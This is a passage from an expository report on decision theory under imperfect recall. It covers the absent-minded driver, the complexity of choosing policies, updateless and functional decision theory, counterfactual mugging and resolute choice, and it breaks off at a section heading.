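Since the two acts are equally good, he has no reason to depart from his plan. The same comparison rules out every other probability. At p = 1/2, for example, his belief in being at the first intersection is 2/3, so continuing is worth 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2 and exiting is worth 4/3. He would rather continue for certain than randomize.

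The plan and the act agree because of how the slope of V is made up. Raising p slightly changes the driver's behaviour at both intersections. At the first, which he always reaches, continuing is better than exiting by 4 − 3p. At the second, which he reaches with probability p, it is worse by 3. The slope of V is therefore (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p. A driver at an intersection compares the same two terms, but divides them by 1 + p, the expected number of intersections he reaches, so that his beliefs add up to 1. He is therefore indifferent between continuing and exiting exactly where the slope is zero.

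But indifference alone doesn't tell him what to do. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, any probability of continuing at this one gives him 1.6. To settle on 2/3, he needs the plan or an argument that only 2/3 is consistent with itself. The comparison can then confirm that choice.

### What the driver controls

Other economists proposed more ways to make the best plan stable. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that Joseph Halpern assumed the driver would reconsider only at the first intersection. They objected that if the driver takes a wish to change the plan as a sign that he is at the first intersection, he should also draw a conclusion when he has no such wish. Milano and Perea have the driver consider, before he decides, where he might be absent-minded, which could be at only one of the exits.

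Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two independent agents, either of whom may act first. This game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent exits with probability 1/3. It also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. They get 0 or 4 depending on who acts first, for an average of 2, which the driver can't achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein took this as a sign that Gilboa had changed the problem. In terms of programs, he added an input that the driver doesn't have, the agent's name. If the agents are named 1 and 2, a single program can exit on 1 and continue on 2, much as Dai's copies return different letters.

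Piccione and Rubinstein did not accept the reply by Aumann and colleagues as the only correct analysis. They asked why a driver who changes his action should treat the change as a one-time event, with no bearing on how he will act later in exactly the same circumstances. This objection is strong if he is choosing which deterministic program to run, because a program that exits at one intersection also exits at the other. It is weaker if the change is only in a single random draw, since one draw can come out as "exit" and the next as "continue" without any change to the program.

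They illustrated their position with a driver who runs a program at each intersection to calculate the rational probability of continuing. After giving its answer, the program offers to replace itself with one that always continues with some other probability. The driver types Y to keep the answer or N to accept the replacement. If the answer is 2/3 and he believes he would have typed Y before, a replacement of 1/3 seems to raise his expected utility from 1.6 to 1.8.

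But typing N is also part of a policy. A driver who types N in these circumstances does so at the first intersection, and the replacement then runs without asking him again at the second. He was therefore wrong to assign probability 2/5 to being at the second intersection. His policy is worth 1, while always typing Y is worth 4/3. The paper *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise accepts that the driver's evaluation of his strategy changes on the road, but argues that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning it.

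Piccione and Rubinstein draw a more modest conclusion. It doesn't matter whether a driver with perfect recall makes a decision at an information set or carries out an earlier one, but it does matter if he is absentminded, and the game tree doesn't specify which he is doing. They call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

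### Beliefs when a decision may repeat

At the intersection, the driver values the trip at 1.6, more than the 4/3 he expected in the bar, although he hasn't learned anything new. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Adam Grove and Halpern pointed out a consequence: in the bar he would consider 4/3 a fair payment for giving up the trip, but on the road he would refuse it.

Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) gives an example in which such a change arises without any choice of route. A passenger always passes X. From there he goes to A or Y with equal probability, and from Y to B or C with equal probability. At X, and again at Y if he gets there, he can buy a lottery ticket for 30 dollars that pays 100 if he ends up at C. At the start, a single ticket has a 1/4 chance of winning, so it loses 5 dollars on average. But if he buys at every opportunity, he loses 30 dollars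 with probability 1/2, loses 60 with probability 1/4, and gains 140 with probability 1/4, for an average gain of 5 dollars.

If he can't tell X from Y and counts opportunities, he assigns probability 2/3 to being at X, where a ticket loses 5 on average, and 1/3 to being at Y, where it gains 20. The ticket then seems worth 10/3. Multiplying this by the 1.5 tickets he can expect to buy gives 5, the value of the policy. His higher valuation on the way is therefore correct for a single purchase, as long as he remembers that he may make more than one.

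Piccione and Rubinstein describe another way to assign beliefs, in which each complete path keeps its prior probability and the agent divides that probability equally among the points on the path where it has to act. For a driver who continues with probability 2/3, the path that ends at the first exit contributes 1/3 to the first intersection. The other paths have a total probability of 2/3, and half of that goes to each intersection. He then believes with probability 2/3, instead of 3/5, that he is at the first intersection.

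They objected that an agent with such beliefs can be led into a losing series of bets. Suppose an agent faces the same situation once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time, it may accept a bet that pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Under the rule, the probability of heads stays 1/2, so each bet looks worth 5 cents. But an agent that always accepts gains $1.10 on heads and loses $2 on tails, an average loss of 45 cents. An agent whose beliefs count opportunities gives heads a probability of only 1/3, so it refuses the bets.

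The objection assumes that the agent evaluates each acceptance separately. If it supposes that accepting once means accepting every time, it compares a gain of 1.10 on heads with a loss of 2 on tails. Tails has a probability of 1/2 under one rule and 2/3 under the other, so the agent refuses under both. The right beliefs therefore depend on what the agent supposes about its other runs. There are four combinations for the driver, if he recalculates his beliefs for any new probability that he assumes he would use throughout:

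| Rule for beliefs | Supposition about the other intersection | What a driver who planned 2/3 prefers |
|---|---|---|
| count intersections | it stays at 2/3 | indifferent, so the plan stands |
| count intersections | it changes too | continue with probability about 0.53 |
| divide each path | it stays at 2/3 | continue for certain |
| divide each path | it changes too | continue with probability 2/3 |

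Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and co-authors have since proved that the two combinations that support the driver's plan also support the best policy in every finite single-player game, however much the player forgets. These combinations are causal decision theory with beliefs that count opportunities, and evidential decision theory with beliefs that divide each path.

The causal result generalises the calculation with the slope of V. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a version of it, in which no change to a single action improves on the best policy if the agent acts as planned everywhere else. The evidential result follows even more simply from the fact that changing the answer to one observation can't affect whether the agent reaches that observation for the first time. Reaching it therefore changes the value of every possible answer by the same terms and factors, so the ranking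 of the answers stays the same.

A policy can pass either test without being the best. The player who forgets whether they chose L or R may follow "L, l", which has a payoff of 1. Changing only the first choice or only the second lowers the payoff to 0, so the policy passes both tests, even though "R, r" gives 2. Comparing whole policies would show that "R, r" is better, but there may be a great many of them to compare.

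The results also apply to a predictor who runs the agent's program, if her run counts as one of the agent's possible situations. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a passenger who plans to pay has two runs on the input "in town", the driver's simulation and the real arrival. Counting opportunities, he gives each a probability of 1/2. If he pays, he loses 1,000 in either case. If he refuses, he loses 1,000,000 in the simulation and nothing in the real arrival, which averages to 500,000. So he pays even though he chooses act by act, if he can't tell the two runs apart and cares in the simulation about what happens to the real passenger.

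## The cost of choosing the whole program in advance

The most direct way to choose a policy is to score every policy and keep the best. For the walker, this took four sums. The work grows very fast when an agent acts more than once, because a policy must specify an action for every history the agent might observe.

Suppose an agent repeatedly takes one of two actions and then receives one of two observations. Over five steps, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible histories after which it may have to act, including the empty history before its first action. These histories can leave out the agent's past actions, because it can work them out from its policy and the observations.

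| Steps | Histories | Policies | Time at a billion policies per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2^31, about 2.1 billion | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | 2^63, about 9.2 × 10^18 | 292 years |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2^1023, about 9 × 10^307 | 3 × 10^291 years |

With |A| actions, |O| observations and n steps, the number of policies is roughly |A|^(|O|^n). This number grows *doubly exponentially* with n, since the exponent grows exponentially.

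Backward induction needs far less work. Its histories have to include past actions, because it chooses the last actions before the earlier ones are fixed. There are 341 such histories for five steps and 349,525 for ten, but it visits each only once and compares two actions there. An agent that decides as it goes can do even less work, since its first action and observation rule out three quarters of the tree.

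Backward induction reduces the computation needed only if the environment responds just to actions the agent has actually taken. If a predictor also considers what the agent would do after other histories, the best action after one history may depend on those other choices. That history then has no fixed value that backward induction can use to evaluate earlier actions.

### A shorter description of a policy

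Backward induction works for one agent facing chance. In a game such as poker, where an opponent holds hidden cards, game theorists used to convert the game tree into a table of strategies that could be exponentially larger than the tree. In 1994 Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel presented the *sequence form*, which avoids the table if the players have perfect recall.

A *sequence* is a list of a player's own observations and actions along a path. The player gives each sequence s a weight x(s), the probability that they would take all the actions in s if the observations came in that order. The empty sequence has weight 1. At each position, the weights of the sequences that continue from it must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. For the walker who can telephone either of two huts, two of these equations are:

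x("good", ridge) + x("good", valley) = 1

x("good", ridge, "clear", high) + x("good", ridge, "clear", low) = x("good", ridge)

She has ten positions with two actions each, which makes 1,024 strategies. Twenty-one weights, ten equations and the rule for the empty sequence replace them. Her probability of taking the high path after "good", ridge, "clear" is x("good", ridge, "clear", high) divided by x("good", ridge).

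Each outcome contributes its utility times its chance probability times one weight to the expected utility. No term multiplies two weights together, so expected utility is linear in the weights. Linear programming, a standard method, can therefore find the best weights efficiently. It also works for two players with opposed interests, using a linear program about as large as the tree.

The equations need perfect recall because without it, more than one sequence can lead to the same position. For example, the player who chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r has an expected payoff of pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q), where p is the probability of L and q is the probability of l. The products of p and q remain because the same q applies after both L and R.

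### What forgetting costs

A problem from logic shows how hard the search can become. A formula consists of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to give every variable a value that makes all the clauses true. The following world program turns it into a decision problem:

```
def world():
    score = 0
    for clause in formula:        # three different variables in each
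        if any(f(v) == wanted for v, wanted in clause):
            score += 1
    return score / len(formula)
```

Chance picks a clause from a formula, and the agent answers "true" or "false" for each of the clause's three variables in turn. The agent observes only the current variable's name and doesn't remember earlier questions or answers, so its policy f gives each variable a single answer. The program returns 1 exactly when f satisfies the whole formula. With 100 variables, there are 2^100 policies. An agent that remembered everything could solve the game with one pass of backward induction. The same code could describe predictors that run f on inputs the agent never receives.

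The logic problem is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

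In *The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form*, Koller and Megiddo (1992) studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff, and harder still if both players have imperfect recall. For players with perfect recall, they gave a method that takes polynomial time in the size of the game tree.

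No opponent is necessary for the difficulty. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, considered whether a single player has any strategy with an expected utility of at least t. The question is NP-hard even if the tree has one of these simple shapes:

- three moves deep, with only one information set;
- four moves deep, with two actions at each information set and no absentmindedness;
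- three moves deep, with three actions at each information set and no absentmindedness.

With one information set, even approximating the best value is hard. Unless NP equals ZPP, no method can get within an arbitrary margin ε of the best value in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. ZPP is the class of problems that a randomised method can solve without error in polynomial time on average. The proof works because expected utility is a polynomial in the player's probabilities, like the absent-minded driver's 4p − 3p², and any polynomial can be turned into such a game.

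The same paper covers the two tests that support the driver's plan. A policy passes the causal test, which uses beliefs that count opportunities, if no small change in its probabilities raises the payoff at first order. Gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the probabilities to raise the payoff, can approach such a policy, but finding a policy that passes the evidential test is NP-hard.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the hardness result with a fixed margin. For any ε between 0 and 1/8, it is NP-complete to distinguish games in which some strategy achieves v from games in which every strategy gets at most v − ε. In the formula game, random answers satisfy each clause with probability 7/8, so some policy always scores at least 7/8, and the difficulty is limited to scores above that.

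They also generated 61 test problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best solution if it finishes, converged only on tiny ones. Methods that search only for policies passing the causal test handled much larger problems. The fastest was *regret matching*, which favours actions in proportion to how much better they would have done than the agent's actual choices. It was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient methods, and its policies were at least as good.

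Finding out what a better memory would be worth can be harder still. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) defines the *value of recall* as the largest factor by which perfect recall could raise the best expected payoff, over all ways of assigning non-negative payoffs to the outcomes. Without absentmindedness, deciding whether this factor reaches a given threshold is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. For a player who forgets nothing, the corresponding question about perfect information is only NP-complete.

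### Teams that cannot communicate

A team whose members share a goal but cannot talk is equivalent to one player who forgets. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes that Gimbert and co-authors used this to study bidding in bridge, where partners cannot see each other's cards.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000, studied teams acting over many steps. The system moves between states with probabilities that depend on the members' actions, and it pays the team a reward at each step. The question is whether some joint policy earns at least a given total on average. The results below assume fewer steps than states:

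| Who acts | What they observe | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| one agent | the state | P-complete |
| one agent | partial information | PSPACE-complete |
| two or more agents | partial information each | NEXP-complete |
| three or more agents | partial information each, which together reveals the state | NEXP-complete |

The first two rows are earlier results by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time, and those in PSPACE with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP is like NP, except that writing down and checking a solution may take exponential time. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time method can solve the team problems. Bernstein and colleagues expect any method to take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

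Problem size here means the size of the description of the states and probabilities, which can be far smaller than the tree. The proof depends on this difference. It uses a square grid to be covered with tiles, under rules about which tiles may be neighbours. Each of two agents learns its own randomly chosen position, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its position, and the team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to a single valid tiling.

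The agents can avoid any loss only if a valid complete tiling exists and both follow the same one. On a grid with 1,024 squares to a side, picking both positions at random takes 40 steps, but the policy must contain an answer for more than a million squares. An agent that considered only its own square could not check its answer against the other agent's.

Restrictions can make such problems much easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), when the agents' combined observations reveal the state, the problem becomes NP-complete if each agent's part of the system changes independently and its observations depend only on that part. If there is also a single shared goal state and costs are uniform, the problem is P-complete.

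### An environment that rewards only one policy

A predictor who can examine an agent's whole policy can make the search for a good policy as hard as possible. In *UDT1.01*, a series of posts on adapting updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power, Diffractor (2024) argues that no general shortcut exists. For any policy, there is an environment that gives a good outcome to an agent with exactly that policy and a terrible outcome to an agent with any other. Trying a wrong policy rules out only that policy, so with five steps and two billion policies, a search would take about a billion trials on average.

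The argument rules out any shortcut that relies on testing policies and works for every environment. Some of these environments could still be easy, because the winning policy might be written plainly in the world program's code. But an arbitrary environment may have no short code, since it can assign a different probability to the next observation for every pair of history and policy. For five steps, that takes about 67 billion numbers.

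Diffractor compares this with learning theory, where no method can learn every possible function but useful methods exist for restricted classes. On this view, earlier work on updateless theory made little progress because it allowed every environment, and the remedy is to restrict the environments and look for structure an agent can use.

The restriction Diffractor proposes is *local affineness*. With two actions and two observations, it means that the probability of the next observation after history h has the form

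c(h) + Σ w(h, h′) · π(h′),

where π(h′) is the agent's probability of taking the second action after history h′, and the sum runs over all histories. The number w(h, h′) measures how much an answer at h′ influences what happens after h. If it is 0.03, switching that answer changes the probability by three percentage points, whatever the rest of the policy is. An environment that rewards only one policy violates this condition, since each right answer matters only if all the others are right too.

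Five steps now require 31 × 32 = 992 numbers instead of 67 billion. The strict version of the condition also requires every policy to produce a probability between 0 and 1. The absolute values of the influences on any one observation therefore add up to at most 1, so an early prediction cannot depend heavily on many later answers.

Even so, an agent can't always choose each answer separately. In Diffractor's *Surprise Game*, the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The expected utility is

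0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4. The probabilities of the observations satisfy the restriction, but the expected utility contains p².

Diffractor therefore settles for gradually improving a policy, which can lead to a bad one. In one version of counterfactual mugging, Omega pays only agents who would pay on both sides of the coin. If the agent pays with probability p on heads and q on tails, its expected utility is 100pq − 5p − 5q, so raising p helps only if q is above 5%, and vice versa. An agent that starts with both at 10% ends up always paying, with an expected utility of 90, while one that starts with both at 1% ends up never paying. Diffractor expects gradient methods to do well when there are very many answers to adjust, but only by analogy with training neural networks.

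The proposed algorithm has terms for how an action affects the future, the past (through predictions), and other branches. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* describes a fourth group of terms, which corrects for a later self that would overlook the special power of early commitments. The series was planned as ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but its page listed only five in December 2025.

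### Functional decision theory as a search

*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* equates the theory with an exhaustive search and writes that search as code. The code runs an environment program, env, on every policy and returns the policy with the highest utility. To model twins playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, env calls the policy twice. Cooperating scores 10 and defecting scores −5, so the search selects cooperation without a special rule for copies.

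The essay explains causal decision theory by adding a line to the environment. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the policy and fills the boxes. The policy then runs again, and an "intervention" overwrites its decision. If the added line can really run, taking both boxes is the right choice. The essay compares this overwriting to a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the agent's hardware just after an accurate prediction. On this account, the two theories differ on what an agent can change in its environment. A causal theorist need not accept this description, since choosing an act by its effects doesn't require believing that a cosmic ray has struck.

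The essay acknowledges that the search is usually impossible, because there are often infinitely many policies. Its examples avoid this by allowing only two. Limiting program length would also make the number of policies finite. There are about 2.2 trillion texts of at most 40 bits, however many histories the agent might face, but almost none of the 2^1023 tables for ten steps can be produced by a program that short. The essay also sets aside the question of where env comes from, and an agent may know too little at the start to write it.

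### Choosing while knowing least

An agent that chooses its whole policy at the start has made no observations and done little or no reasoning. It can make up for the missing observations by choosing a policy that specifies an action for each possible observation, such as each forecast it might receive. Planning for the results of mathematical computations is harder. Estimating how well a policy would do is itself a computation, and its result can change the agent's choice just as a forecast can. The agent could add every possible result to its table of observations and actions, but evaluating the larger table would require further computations, whose results it would also have to plan for.

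An agent can also do worse by thinking before it chooses a policy. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, with odd for tails and even for heads. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each side a probability of 1/2 and values a policy of paying at 45. If it calculates the digit before choosing and finds that it is odd, the prior it uses to compare policies no longer includes the even case, so it values paying at −10.

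Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a compromise based on a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs. One can picture it as a market in which the price of a statement is its current probability. By definition, no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits against these prices while risking only a limited loss. An agent that has time to run the market to stage n proceeds as follows:

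1. It runs the market to a much earlier stage m, for example the logarithm of n.
2. Using the probabilities at stage m, it picks the program with the highest expected utility from a list. Each program takes the state of the market at stage n as its input and returns an action.
3. It runs the market to stage n, gives the result to the chosen program, and carries out the action.

Occasionally the agent instead picks a program at random to learn what other policies would do. With a base-2 logarithm and n = 1,000,000, m is about 20. The agent again makes an unconditional choice of a program with a parameter, but the observation is now what it will later believe about mathematics.

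The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor and can work out what is in the opaque box. An agent that used this knowledge directly would take both boxes, and the predictor could foresee that. If m is early enough, the predictor can repeat the agent's choice of program and respond to it, so the agent does best to pick a program that takes one box.

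The agent must choose its program at a stage m late enough for the market's probabilities to be sensible, but early enough that they don't yet settle the facts the agent wants to treat as open. If Omega used a digit that was easier to compute, the agent would have to choose earlier, with worse probabilities for everything else. Demski called the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on where to set m.

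In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how to use stage m. Martín Soto replied that extra stages can help in particular cases but leave the earliest stage just as badly informed. He argued that an agent can know in advance which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information or was lucky in its prior.

In *Troll Bridge*, choosing earlier seems only to delay the failure. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying away is worth 5, but if the agent crosses because of a random trial, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove at stage m that crossing yields 0. It would then cross only in a random trial, so crossing would yield 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields 0, so it stays away. m eventually reaches a stage that contains the proof, however slowly it grows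 with n. Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and suggested testing it with a market in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth wants to cross.

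## Whether rational choice concerns acts or policies

The act that an agent's best policy prescribes after an observation is often also the best act given what the agent then knows. In counterfactual mugging, however, the best policy is to pay Omega if the coin lands tails, even though an agent that has seen tails gains nothing by paying. Whether paying is rational at that point depends on how a policy's merits affect the rationality of the individual acts it prescribes.

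### From the best policy to the act

The case for paying runs as follows, for any observation o and act a:

1. Judged by the prior, the best policy includes doing a on o.
2. It is rational to choose the best policy.
3. If it is rational to choose a policy, then it is rational to do what it prescribes for each observation when that observation comes.
4. So doing a on o is rational.

The first premise can be settled by calculation, given a prior and a way to evaluate policies. The second premise treats a policy as something the agent can choose. This works for a programmer who writes an agent and then deploys it, but it works less well for a person who first hears of Omega's offer after the toss. The third premise, which I will call the *transfer premise*, applies a judgment about the whole policy, made before any observation, to a single act by an agent that now knows more.

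The transfer premise is harmless in the doctor's case because, after any test result with positive probability, her best policy prescribes an act that is also best once she updates on the result. This agreement is not guaranteed when a predictor runs the agent's program on observations the agent doesn't make, so the premise then needs a separate argument.

### The imitation argument

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a policy chooser can always imitate an agent that updates, but not the reverse. They conclude from this that policy choosers do better wherever the two methods differ, and that choosing policies is closer to what we mean by taking the best available action.

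The comparison holds when policies are judged by the prior, provided that the payoff depends only on the policy and that comparing policies uses no resources. It is less clear what this shows about the act of paying after tails. A policy's expected utility averages over heads and tails, but among agents that have seen tails, those that refuse are 10 richer. A defender of refusing can therefore accept that an engineer who supplies an agent before the toss should supply one that pays. Soares and Fallenstein themselves observe that causal decision theory recommends building agents that refuse blackmail, although it recommends that a blackmailed agent pay. A causal theorist sees no contradiction, because the engineer's choice affects whether the blackmailer makes her demand, and the agent chooses only after she has made it.

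### What an agent would bind itself to do

Another argument for the transfer premise starts from what an act-by-act chooser would do if it could commit itself in advance. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that follows causal decision theory and is about to be copied, after which it will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. If it doesn't change, both defect and it gets 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy inherits the change and the agent gets 2. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the rewrite before the copying but not afterward, when the rewrite would no longer affect the copy, even though the agent's preferences are the same at both times.

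Soares and Fallenstein infer that agents do better when they act as they would have bound themselves to act. But binding oneself to an act has different effects from performing it without having been bound. Fire insurance, for example, is worth buying before a fire, but it doesn't follow that an uninsured owner should buy it after the house has burned down. The inference from "I would have bound myself to do this" to "I should do this" relies on the transfer premise, so it can't establish that premise.

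The argument also supports less than a full updateless policy. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call *retro blackmail*, a researcher has taken a copy of an agent's original source code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the agent 150 million dollars each unless the agent pays her 100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Before she decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.

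The rewrite is the better policy, since she could tell from the original code that the agent would make it. But a causal agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what she concludes from code she already has. If it is sure that the version she is studying would decline the rewrite, it expects the virus either way, and it would rather lose 100 million than 150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay 49 million to avoid the rewrite. So an agent that commits to a policy whenever causal reasoning recommends doing so will keep losing in problems that began before it committed.

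### Resolute choice

Philosophers had an earlier version of this dispute, about agents whose preferences do not fit expected utility. McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) contrasts three ways of making a series of decisions. A *myopic* chooser takes each decision as it comes. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will later want to do and considers only plans she would carry out. A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and follows it, even where she would choose differently without it.

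The doctor under the hospital's 1% ceiling shows the difference. Before the test, the ceiling allows her to treat only the patients who test positive, but if she applies it after a negative result, she has to treat. On average, the three kinds of doctor fare as follows:

- The myopic doctor sets out to treat only positive patients, changes her mind after each negative result, and loses 10.
- The sophisticated doctor foresees this, so she doesn't count the better plan among her options. She also loses 10, unless a colleague offers to carry out that plan for her. At a fee of 1 per patient she would accept, and lose 4.3.
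- The resolute doctor carries out the plan herself and loses 3.3.

Whatever the test shows, the resolute doctor is better off by the amount of the fee than the one who hired a colleague. McClennen's main argument for resoluteness has this form. According to *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of the book, a sophisticated chooser will sometimes pay someone else for a service when she could do better by performing it herself.

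The chapter also sets out the obvious objection that an agent can't carry out her resolutions, because when the later decision arrives she will choose as she would if she were facing it fresh. If so, people who try to be resolute will end up acting myopically, and a resolute plan is no argument against sophisticated choice because nobody can carry it out.

If the objection is about what agents are able to do, it has little force against a program, which only has to store its policy and look up the answer. The objection is stronger if it asks what reason the doctor has, once she sees a negative result, to follow a plan that her own standard now forbids. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys several answers. Some focus on whether it is rational not to reconsider. Others evaluate ways of deliberating instead of acts, and defend acting on a beneficial way of deliberating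 even against one's present preferences. This defence applies the transfer premise to ways of deliberating instead of policies.

In the book's next chapter, *Connections*, McClennen describes resoluteness as a solution to a very specific problem, not as a general theory. The problem arises for agents whose evaluations can't be reconciled with expected utility, whereas an agent facing Omega may maximise expected utility. If that agent first hears of the offer after the toss, it also has no plan to follow. McClennen did raise the possibility that an agent should consider what it would have resolved to do if it had thought about the matter earlier. With that extension, resolute choice recommends paying Omega.

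### Whether a tree and its table are the same problem

McClennen's analysis also helps to explain a disagreement about trees and tables. Three of the conditions he discusses are roughly these:

- *Agreement with the table*: what the agent chooses in a tree has the same consequences as what it would choose from the table of plans.
- *Separability*: at a later point in the tree, the agent chooses as it would if the tree began there.
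- *Dynamic consistency*: the agent carries out the plan it chose.

*Reinterpreting dynamic consistency* (1990), another chapter, reports a theorem about agents whose evaluations violate an ordering condition or an independence condition. For any such agent, there is a tree in which agreement with the table, separability and a technical condition together lead it to abandon its own plan. The doctor under the ceiling is in this position, because agreement with the table requires her to treat only positive patients, while separability requires her to treat after a negative result.

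The economist Peter Hammond holds that the tree and the table must agree. *Consequentialist constructions* (1990) quotes his principle that the structure of a tree must not affect the consequences of acceptable behaviour. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Hammond also required behaviour to be consistent between a tree and its subtrees, and showed that an agent who meets these requirements must satisfy the independence axiom. An agent whose behaviour is also continuous must maximise expected utility. On this view, the doctor's trouble comes from the ceiling. In a later paper, Hammond reached similar conditions from the idea that a rational agent avoids consequences it can foresee regretting.

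The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld regards the tree and the table as different problems. In the table the agent can choose any plan, but at the start of the tree it can only predict its later acts. A doctor who will treat after a negative result has not passed up the plan that loses 3.3, because that plan was never available to her. However, Seidenfeld doesn't defend her preferences. Rabinowicz (1995) reports Seidenfeld's proof that sophisticated agents who violate independence also violate *dynamic substitution*, which Seidenfeld considers a condition of coherence. This principle requires a plan to remain acceptable when an equally good option replaces one at a later decision point.

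Neither position settles what to do about Omega. Hammond's trees contain decisions and chance events, but no event that depends on the agent's whole plan. Counterfactual mugging fits into such a tree if Omega's prediction is treated as a chance event. Refusing is then better by 5 on average whichever prediction Omega has made, since it saves 10 half the time, so refusing is the best choice in both the tree and the table. Paying is the best policy only if the prediction is allowed to vary with the policy. Whether to allow this is a question about what the agent supposes. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates it from the question of how choices before and after information should be related, but adds that theorems rule out some combinations of answers to the two.

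### Good dispositions and irrational acts

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave a well-known case in which a person has good reason to become irrational, which would be impossible if the transfer premise held for dispositions in general. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer affect him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he then says and does is not. Chappell asks more generally whether it is always rational to act on a disposition that it is rational to acquire.

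A defender of the premise can reply that the drugged man is no longer choosing. But an agent that pays Omega chooses with full understanding of its situation. For such cases, MacAskill (2019) raises a sharper objection in *A critique of functional decision theory*, arguing that the theory violates a basic constraint he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this constraint, an agent that is certain what each option will yield should take the one that yields most. After tails, the agent knows that paying costs 10 and brings nothing, since it would have received the 100 only if the coin had landed heads.

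Whether the agent knows this depends on how Omega makes predictions. If Omega simulates the agent seeing tails whenever the coin lands heads, an agent who sees tails may be in the simulation or in the real world, like the hitchhiker who can't tell the driver's simulation from his arrival in town. If the agent considers the two equally likely and cares about the real payoff, paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = 45 on average. It therefore pays even though it updates on everything it knows, and this argument doesn't need the transfer premise. But if Omega predicts by proving a theorem about the agent's code, there is no second run for the agent to be in, and MacAskill's objection applies in full.

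Defenders of functional decision theory also point out that agents who follow it end up richer in many of these problems. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* replies with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Schwarz grants that those who take one box mostly end up richer, but still considers it rational to take both, because the agent gets 1,000 more that way whatever it sees. On his view, the people who got rich chose badly from a better set of options. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how well it serves the agent. Comparing winnings can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree on who ends up richer but disagree about whether that shows who chose rationally.

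### Separate theories for acts, policies and agents

Both sides of the dispute may be right, but about different questions. Demski attributes this view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann. As Demski describes it, updateless decision theory evaluates policies by the standard of evidential decision theory, while the usual evidential and causal theories evaluate acts, which explains why their answers differ. Demski reads MacAskill as holding a similar view.

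Cole Wyeth, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, proposes a division into three subjects:

| Subject | What it asks |
|---|---|
| action theory | Which action is best? |
| policy theory | Which policy is best, if the environment may read the policy? |
| agent theory | Which agent is it best to build, given physical limits such as computing power? |

Wyeth classes causal decision theory, and loosely evidential decision theory, as action theories, and functional decision theory as a policy theory. He thinks functional decision theory is correct within its domain, but he expects it to outperform causal decision theory only in a narrow range of problems, unless the agents are simple programs that others can copy exactly.

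The division fits the cases in this report well. For the walker, the best acts make up the best policy, but in counterfactual mugging they don't. Policy theory isn't enough for Tennenholtz's game of programs, because clique and fan have the same policy but get different payoffs.

On this view the transfer premise is false, because "the best policy pays on tails" and "paying on tails is irrational" are both true. These claims are consistent, but an agent that has seen tails must still either hand over the money or keep it. If its question is which act to perform, action theory answers it and policy theory only gives advice to programmers, so the view is not a compromise with those who defend paying.

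### Demski's reply

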